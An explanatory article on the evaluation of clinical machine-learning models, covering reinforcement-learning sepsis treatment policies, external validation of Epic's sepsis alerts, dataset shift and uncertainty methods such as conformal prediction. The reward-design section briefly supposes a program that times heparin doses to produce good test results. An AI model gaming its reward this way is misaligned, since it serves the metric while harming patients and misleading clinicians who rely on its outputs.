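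The "max" in the formula makes this worse. It always picks the action with the highest estimate, and when estimates rest on few examples, the highest is often just the one with the largest error. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, warn that common algorithms can select unsafe treatments for this reason. They tested an alternative called conservative Q-learning on records of sepsis and type 2 diabetes. In simplified form, it minimises:

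prediction error + α × (average Q of the actions the algorithm favours − average Q of the actions doctors took)

The second part lowers the value of treatments that the algorithm rates highly but doctors rarely used. A larger α makes the policy more cautious, but the policy may then copy the most common treatment even where a rarer one is better. Nambiar and colleagues therefore trained the algorithm on extra copies of the rarer decisions. They also tested a separate filter that blocks recommendations outside safety guidelines.

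### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

Once researchers have a policy, they need to estimate how patients would do under it, using records of patients whom doctors treated by their own judgement. This is off-policy evaluation. The usual approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. The weight of one patient is:

w = product over all steps t of [π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)]

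Each π is the probability of choosing the patient's actual treatment aₜ in state sₜ, under either the new policy or the doctors' usual practice. To estimate the new policy's value, researchers multiply each patient's total reward by the patient's weight and average the results.

Most learned policies recommend exactly one treatment in each state. If the doctor gave a different treatment at any step, the numerator of one fraction is zero, so the patient's whole weight is zero. For example, if doctors choose the policy's dose with probability 0.4 at each of ten steps, the chance that a patient received the recommended dose all ten times is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. In a database of 20,000 patients, the estimate would then depend on about two patients, each with a weight of roughly 9,500. With survival scored as +100 and death as −100, each of these patients would raise or lower the estimate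 by almost 50 points.

The real data also had few usable patients. Of the 3,855 in the test set that Gottesman and colleagues used, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients were also unusual, staying about 15 hours on average compared with 52 for the whole group. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

Weighted importance sampling reduces the large swings by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, but it introduces bias. When Gottesman and colleagues used a method of this kind, the best-scoring policy was never to give fluids or vasopressors. The only patients who counted towards that score were those who had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with.

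Another option is to fit a model of how patients respond to treatment and use it to simulate the policy. On the same data, this method estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, even though a value of 50 corresponded to no deaths.

Insulin dosing is easier to study than sepsis treatment because a glucose sensor measures the effect of each decision within hours. In sepsis, up to 20 decisions may lead to a single outcome, and a patient can survive despite a bad dose or die despite good ones.

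### Choosing what to reward

A reward for survival matches what patients want, but it gives the algorithm little information about any single dose. Researchers can add rewards for better blood pressure or blood results during treatment. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such rewards need a lot of expert input and can have unintended results. For example, Challen and colleagues (2019) imagined a program that times its heparin doses to produce good test results.

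Doctors have made similar mistakes without AI. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) cites trials in which treatments aimed at improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse long-term survival. An algorithm with the same targets could make the same mistake more consistently.

### The AI Clinician

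The best-known attempt to learn a sepsis treatment policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, based mainly at Imperial College London, published in 2018. It used 750 patient states, four-hour steps and a reward based on 90-day survival. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* claimed that the value of the AI's chosen treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". It also reported that in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the AI's.

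Gottesman and colleagues had shown earlier that year why the second finding might not be strong evidence. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But the plots had much the same shape for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the dose levels a policy could recommend were small, so a large gap usually meant a large actual dose and a very ill patient. Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician coauthors also co-wrote this critique, so the team knew these problems well.

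Jeter, Josef and colleagues challenged the claim in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients and found that a policy of giving no drugs beat the doctors in most runs. They also objected to the four-hour steps and argued for considering short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure.

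Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter's team had used a different model and included only patients who had received both drugs. They agreed that the no-drug score was misleading because it counted only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained their own result. On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it was not simply favouring patients who needed no treatment. This is a reasonable defence against one kind of bias, but other differences between patients could still have produced the result.

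They also said they had excluded rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. Excluding rare treatments gives some protection against bizarre advice, but it does little to make the evaluation more reliable. If doctors choose the recommended dose 5% of the time at each of ten steps, about one patient in ten trillion will follow the whole policy.

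As a further check, the team simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' own policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, close to the real figure of 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduced care as doctors already gave it. The AI Clinician's advice matters most where it differs from that care, but the team had no real mortality figure for those cases to compare with a simulation.

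Komorowski and colleagues had tested the system only on past records and said it was "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use. A 2025 review by Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, *Transforming sepsis management*, still lists it as not deployed. Some later safety research studied the people receiving the advice. One simulation gave clinicians unsafe sepsis recommendations. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had experts score the possible treatments for each case, so it relies on expert opinion instead of survival estimates from records.

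### The OVISS vasopressin study

Seven years after the AI Clinician, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addressed a narrower problem. It used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start vasopressin. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors can then add vasopressin as a second vasopressor, but guidelines give little help on when.

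Researchers learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. The only decision each hour was whether to start vasopressin, which is a much easier problem than choosing among 25 treatments. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ function and lactate, a blood marker of shock.

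In the 227 outside hospitals, doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, while the rule recommended it for 87%. The rule also recommended starting it at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 when doctors started it. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

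In the OVISS study, Kalimouttou and colleagues used existing data to evaluate a rule that covers only when to start vasopressin. They state that they "did not prospectively test" the rule, and no patient in the study received vasopressin because the algorithm recommended it. Papareddy and colleagues mistakenly call OVISS a "prospective validation study" and say that it tested recommendations for vasopressors and fluids in real intensive-care units.

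The result could therefore still come from confounding. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors controlled it, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. That is a moderate effect for something as important as an uncontrolled infection, but it would have to be in addition to the effects of everything the researchers adjusted for.

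The finding also depended on how the analysis was set up. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when each part of the reward had equal weight. The reward may have favoured the drug, because vasopressin raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, and the algorithm earned points for both whether or not the patient lived longer.

Earlier randomised trials also give some reason for caution. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading AI studies, notes that pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The benefit in OVISS is larger than these trials would suggest. The difference could come from better timing, since the trials did not use this rule, or from confounding. The critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said in a CHEST Physician interview, *Study shows earlier vasopressin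 initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### Newer methods with the same weakness

Learned policies are still hard to evaluate, even with better algorithms. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied conservative Q-learning to steroid doses, using records of 3,070 patients and another 372 in a second database. The learned policy had an estimated value of 1.94, compared with 1.84 for the doctors' decisions.

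Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the study's scoring scale. The study scored each survivor +1 and each death −1. Since 38.6% of the patients died, the doctors' average should be about 0.23 from survival alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested small bonuses for improving organ function and blood sugar, worth at most 0.15 a day. Even if every patient had earned the full bonus on all seven days, the doctors' average would be below 1.3. Either the evaluation was far too optimistic, or the researchers used a different scale from the one they describe.

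They also chose the variables for the patient's state by how well each predicted death. This is a sensible way to build a risk score, but a treatment policy also needs the variables that influenced the doctors' choices, and some of these may predict death only weakly.

### Ventilators and insulin

Learned ventilator policies have a similar problem. Gottesman and colleagues trained one algorithm to decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options.

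The right setting can also depend on a difference between patients that the state leaves out. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two inflammatory types of this severe lung condition. Keeping a high pressure in the lungs between breaths appeared to harm patients of one type and possibly helped those of the other. If the state doesn't include the type, a policy may learn a compromise that suits neither group. Models can now identify the types quite well from routine data, so researchers could add them to the state.

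The evidence on AI in mechanical ventilation is generally weak. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review by Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), cites an assessment of 95 studies, 89% of which had a high risk of bias. Most of the studies analysed past records from a single hospital.

Insulin policies have come closer to use in patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a system by Jafar and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to advise people who inject insulin several times a day and was tested in simulations and in patients. In the hospital trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors accepted nearly all the doses that a machine-learning system recommended. It helped these projects that researchers could see within hours or days whether glucose had improved.

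### What a trial would need

Randomisation would remove most doubts about confounding, because chance, rather than a doctor's view of the patient, would decide whose treatment followed the policy. But randomised trials are slow and expensive when the outcome is death. A conventional trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 36%. The OVISS team planned to try its model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. As of May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still considered most evidence on learned fluid strategies retrospective and useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

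Gottesman and colleagues expect clinicians to refuse treatments that lack a clinical rationale, and think they would be right to. Greater trust in these systems would help researchers recruit for trials, but only the trials could show whether the policies save lives. Even complete trust would not fix the patient records, which include almost no patients who were treated as the new policies recommend and omit some of the reasons for past treatment.

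Researchers can also test the medical idea without the algorithm. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial, VASSPR, in which whole hospitals switch between two thresholds for starting vasopressin. Under the lower threshold, doctors start it when a patient's dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Under the higher one, they start it at 0.4. Doctors can depart from the threshold when they think a patient needs something else. If the lower threshold saves lives, hospitals could add it to a written protocol without using a learned model.

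## Why a model that passed its tests can fail in a hospital

A prediction is easier to check than a treatment policy because the records usually show whether it came true. Developers normally set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the patients it has not seen. This catches a model that has only memorised its training cases. But the test patients usually come from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, so the test cannot show how well the model will work with other doctors, scanners or a different mix of illnesses.

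### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model multiplies facts about the patient by fixed weights and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

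The low figure of 0.63 comes from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which tested the model at Michigan Medicine, where none of the development data had come from. The test used records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, with a new score every 15 minutes. A stay counted as sepsis if it met federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. The researchers left out scores that came too late to be useful and counted any score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommends.

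Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33%. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis, which gives a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly in only 183 stays, or about one in every 38 stays with an alert.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company argued that the threshold was too low for ward staff and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It also said that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would then miss even more. The choice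 of threshold also can't explain the area under the curve of 0.63, because that measure takes every threshold into account.

The gap probably came in large part from how Epic had labelled its data. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would notice, and when. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not clinically meaningful, but he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

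These results would also change with the prevalence of sepsis, even if the model stayed the same. Among 1,000 patients, a prevalence of 7% gives 23 correct alerts and 158 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 13%. At 2%, there are about 7 correct alerts and 167 false ones, and the positive predictive value is about 4%. Staff would then have to check 26 flagged patients to find one case, instead of 8.

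### Shortcuts

A model can also do well in tests by using a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in the data but is of little use in practice. For example, if a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, a model might learn to recognise images from that machine instead of the disease. It would still score well on other patients from the same hospital.

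The first Epic model had a similar problem because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the order is a good sign of sepsis, but an alert based on it only repeats the doctor's suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine by scoring the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

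| Predictions included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Before any such order, the model did no better than chance. It may have done worse then partly because less data is available early in a stay, but that is also when an alert is most useful.

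### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, about twice that of the first version.

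The new model also seems to depend less on what clinicians already suspect. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the area under the curve was still 0.80 to 0.90. However, all these figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic says the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

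Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of a sepsis prediction model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The area under the curve was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 when they used only predictions from before the first lactate order. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore still come from clinicians already suspecting sepsis, although the mix of patients may also have differed between the two analyses.

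The results look worse when researchers judge each prediction separately. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard, untuned version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The area under the curve was 0.86 when the study used one score per stay. It was 0.62 when the study used every prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

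The usual method overstates how well a model would work on a ward, because it takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, and a nurse doesn't know in advance which eight hours those will be. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, muting them for eight hours after each one. The area under the curve fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later correct alert. Local training may help a lot, since Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for individual predictions over eight hours, but the two studies calculated the figure differently.

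### Dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, lists several causes, including different patients, changes over time, inconsistent definitions of a disease and different scanners. A new scanner may produce images with more contrast or less noise. A radiologist usually adjusts with little trouble, but the model receives only the brightness of each pixel, and the new scanner changes those values even when the patient's body is the same.

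The first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems. This finding comes from a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined these results with those of two other studies and found an average area under the curve of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation in the results to real differences between settings rather than chance.

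Sensitivity and specificity can differ between hospitals, which complicates the base-rate calculation because it assumes they stay the same. In the 2026 test of the second version, 4.1% of the encounters included at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Lower prevalence alone would have given MetroHealth a larger share of false alarms, but its positive predictive value was higher than Michigan's (20% vs. 13%) because its specificity was also higher (96% vs. 83%). A hospital therefore can't predict its own false alarms by correcting another hospital's results for prevalence.

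A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could alert at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more patients with sepsis.

A change in definitions or coding can alter a model's results even if the patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three established definitions of sepsis. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the area under the curve from 0.85 to 0.94.

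Data also go out of date. Researchers often train intensive-care models on MIMIC-IV, a public database. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) points out that the database covers a single centre and ends in 2019. It therefore contains no patients with COVID-19.

### Weak subgroups behind a good average

A model can perform well on average but poorly for some patients. Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25 for everyone and found large differences by age.

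| Age | Stays | Stays with sepsis | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Patients without sepsis who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 35% | 1% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 59% | 9% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67% | 32% |
| All | 31,951 | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62% | 12% |

The model was weakest at telling patients apart in the oldest group, which had more than half of the sepsis cases. For the youngest patients the area under the curve was good, but the shared threshold was too high and the model missed about two-thirds of their cases. (There were only 54 of these, so the estimate is rough.)

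The overall false-alarm rate is an average of the rates for each group:

overall rate = Σ (group's share of patients without sepsis × group's false-alarm rate)

If a hospital admitted only people over 69, its rate would be 32% instead of 12%, even if the model handled each patient as before. A model that performs poorly on one subgroup can therefore fail overall at a hospital with more of those patients.

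Easy comparisons, such as ranking a patient with sepsis above one with a sprained ankle, can also raise the area under the curve. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases, the area under the curve was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters.

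### Equal scores from different models

Training data rarely determine a single best model, because several models can fit the data equally well while relying on different features. Researchers call this underspecification. In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such models can behave very differently once conditions change, but they propose a conceptual framework and do not test it clinically.

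Two sepsis models might each be wrong about 10% of test patients, with one depending mainly on lactate and the other on pulse and temperature. If they are wrong about different patients, they disagree about 20% of all test patients despite having the same score. If the hospital then starts to reserve lactate tests for intensive care, the first model gets worse on the wards and the second does not. The hospital could not have learned from the original test which model to buy.

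The sepsis treatment policies that changed when Gottesman and colleagues regrouped the same patients had a related problem.

### Feedback from the model's own alerts

Once staff act on a model's predictions, the model affects the data researchers use to judge it. In the 2026 study of the second Epic version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. Suppose the model flags a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis, and her doctor orders both as a precaution. If she then meets the study's definition, the study counts the false alarm as correct.

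When a model predicts something that treatment can prevent, a correct alert can look like a false alarm. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before any organ fails, the record shows an alert with no sepsis after it. A developer who retrains the model on such records may teach it to stop flagging patients like the ones it helped.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may have inflated their results, but note that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch and that all four sites had already used alerts from the first version. This makes a large new effect unlikely, but it doesn't show how much sepsis alerts in general influence doctors' orders. The silent tests are more reassuring because staff at Tufts and Mass General Brigham never saw the new model's scores. It still reached 0.86 and 0.89 per stay, so feedback probably accounts for little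 of its improvement.

### How language models fail

A sepsis model produces a score between 0 and 100, and always gives the same score for the same data. Researchers can compare thousands of these scores with what happened to the patients. Language models are harder to test because they usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. A hospital that asks each test question only once will not learn how often the model answers that question correctly.

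Models can also invent things. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. In one of its examples, a model summarising a published case wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the findings from the emergency department. Such an error is hard to spot because it is plausible and reads as fluently as the correct findings around it. A clinician has to check the original record to find it, and if she does not, the next doctor may treat it as fact.

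Kim and colleagues found that hallucinations became less common when models reasoned step by step or searched for information first, but did not disappear. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so current error rates may be quite different.

### Failures after release

Some failures lead to a recall, in which the maker corrects a device or takes it off the market. Xiao and colleagues note that AI-enabled surgical systems have been linked to patient injuries and to recalls within months of approval. This is weak evidence about the models, since a surgical system can also fail because of a mechanical part, ordinary software or poor instructions.

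Recalls also miss many prediction failures. When a model misses a sepsis case, it produces no alert, so staff have nothing to report unless someone later compares the scores with the outcomes. Michigan researchers published such a comparison for Epic's first sepsis model about three years after its release. According to Epic figures cited by Wong, Currey and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new one.

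Some models have had promising results after release. Hadweh and colleagues describe TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins and studied at several hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to its alerts within three hours than when they did not. The study did not randomise patients, so those who got a quick response may have differed in other ways.

### Average errors and individual errors

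A positive predictive value of 13% means that about seven of every eight alerts are false. A hospital can use this figure to decide how many nurses it needs, but not to identify which alerts are true. A nurse does that by examining the patient. A device that acts on its own has no nurse to do this, so it needs a way to detect doubtful cases before it delivers treatment.

The average also doesn't show how errors are spread over time or across patients. Suppose an insulin controller gets 1% of its doses wrong, or about three a day. If these errors are hours apart and fairly small, the controller can correct each one after the next few readings. But it would have the same error rate if it worked perfectly for four days and then got every dose wrong for an hour, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar. The errors could also all fall on one patient in a hundred, who would get the wrong dose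 every time.

Insulin controllers have dose caps and fallback modes that give some protection even against errors the device can't detect. A learned model that chose treatments for sepsis would need similar protection, but a safe limit is much harder to set when both too much treatment and too little can kill the patient.

A model's score may not show when its prediction is wrong. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Even if it did, the 60% would describe a group of patients with similar data, and the model might be badly wrong about some of them because of factors missing from the data. Researchers have developed methods to flag doubtful cases, but a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well those methods work. A model that makes fewer errors can be more dangerous to connect to a pump than one that makes more, if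 it gives no warning of its errors.

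## Whether a model can warn that it is about to be wrong

A nurse can recognize a false sepsis alert by examining the patient, but a device that acts alone needs some other warning that it may be wrong.

Engineers certify ordinary safety-critical software partly by checking every path it can take. Valentin (2022) explains in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that this is not feasible for neural networks, which often link millions of intermediate calculations. One alternative is to look for signs of error while the model runs. Researchers have tried correcting the model's probabilities, comparing several models, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and returning a set of possible answers with a known error rate. A hospital can use any of these methods to decide when the model should decline to answer.

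### Calibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk of sepsis, about 30% should develop it. Many models' raw scores are not calibrated, so developers use scores and outcomes from patients who were not in the training data to fit a curve that converts each score into a probability. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps.

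To measure how well this worked, researchers sort patients into bands of similar stated risk and compute:

calibration error = Σ (share of patients in band × |average stated risk − observed frequency|)

A model can have a low error and still be unable to identify the patients it is wrong about. If 7% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a model that gives everyone a 7% risk is perfectly calibrated, but a nurse can't use its predictions to distinguish one patient from another.

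Calibration can also fail when a disease becomes more or less common. Suppose a model is calibrated for a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, and a second hospital, where only 5% have it, starts using the model. Even if septic patients look the same in both hospitals, and so do patients without sepsis, a stated risk of 60% at the second hospital means a real risk of about 42%.

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained and calibrated five kidney-disease models on records from a hospital in India, then applied them to 97 patients in Boston. The calibration error rose from at most 0.022 to between 0.68 and 0.76. The test was unusually harsh because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs and the models ranked those patients little better than chance. It shows that calibrated probabilities can fail badly,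 but gives little evidence of how often they do in practice.

### Disagreement among models

Several models trained for the same task can each examine a case, and the share that agree with the main model indicates how much to trust its answer. This method does not require access to the main model's inner workings, so a hospital can use it to check a commercial product.

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to check an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding in the skull. They ran the product and the five models on 2,919 head scans.

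| Checking models | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was a useful warning, but all five models shared the product's error on 138 of the 592 scans it got wrong. Most of those 138 scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that closely resembled one. Models that learn from similar scans can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

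The warnings also take up radiologists' time. Fang and colleagues estimated the effect of flagging only the results with low agreement, assuming that radiologists would correct the errors. If 5% of patients had bleeds, flagging positive results would raise accuracy by a relative 38%, with false warnings in 0.14% of cases. Flagging negative results would raise it by only 0.41%, with false warnings in 1.4% of cases. A hospital might therefore want warnings only when the product reports a bleed.

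### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares a new case with the training data and scores how unusual it is. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system withholds the prediction or asks a person to check it. This can catch unfamiliar cases that ordinary confidence scores miss. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* points out that a model can confidently assign a familiar label to a type of tumour that was not in its training data.

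Some unfamiliar inputs are much easier to detect than others. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests for medical images, has separate categories for images from a different device, images of an unseen disease and images of a different organ. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, a detector for a lung-cancer model caught 91.9% of unfamiliar slides, and 90% of the slides it flagged were unfamiliar. However, the unfamiliar slides (698 in the study's preprint) came from cancers outside the lung, and a lung slide from a new scanner would probably be harder to detect.

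A model may also classify an unfamiliar input correctly. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) tested this with fetal ultrasound. Models trained to recognise the scanner were best at detecting changes in image quality, but those changes often did not affect the diagnosis, and the models were worse at identifying images the main model would misclassify.

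A sepsis model called COMPOSER has used this kind of detector at two emergency departments in San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* explains that COMPOSER labels outlying and unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" to reduce false alarms. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that introducing COMPOSER was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. The evaluation was a quality-improvement project, not a randomised trial, and it did not separate the effect of declining doubtful cases from the effect of the alerts.

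### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and lets the user choose how often the set may miss the right one. It can be added to almost any model. For a model that chooses among several diagnoses, the usual "split" version works like this:

1. Take 99 patients whom the model did not train on and whose correct diagnoses doctors have established.
2. Give each patient a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
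3. Sort the scores. For an error target of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new patient, compute the same score for every possible diagnosis, and keep those at or below the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.70, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. When the model gives a breathless patient a 50% chance of pneumonia, 35% of heart failure and 15% of a clot in the lung, the set is pneumonia and heart failure.

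The method guarantees that:

P(the set contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error target, here 0.1. The guarantee assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 earlier ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 patients are equally probable. Her score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will return larger sets.

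The 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration groups. With only 99 calibration patients, the true figure for one threshold could easily be 86% or 94%. It can also hide a group for whom the method works badly. If the sets contain the right answer for 45% of patients in one tenth of the population and 95% of everyone else, overall coverage is still:

0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 95% = 90%

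The gap can be larger than this in real data. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths using 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals, with separate hospitals for calibration and testing. One model's prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the method could meet its overall target while usually predicting survival for the patients who died.

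Separate thresholds for different groups can help. When You and colleagues calibrated by predicted risk and outcome together, coverage among patients who died rose to 90.8%. But for 63.7% of all patients, the set contained both "survives" and "dies", which doesn't help a doctor. Each group also needs enough calibration patients. With a 10% error target, a group with fewer than nine gets an infinite threshold, so every set contains every answer.

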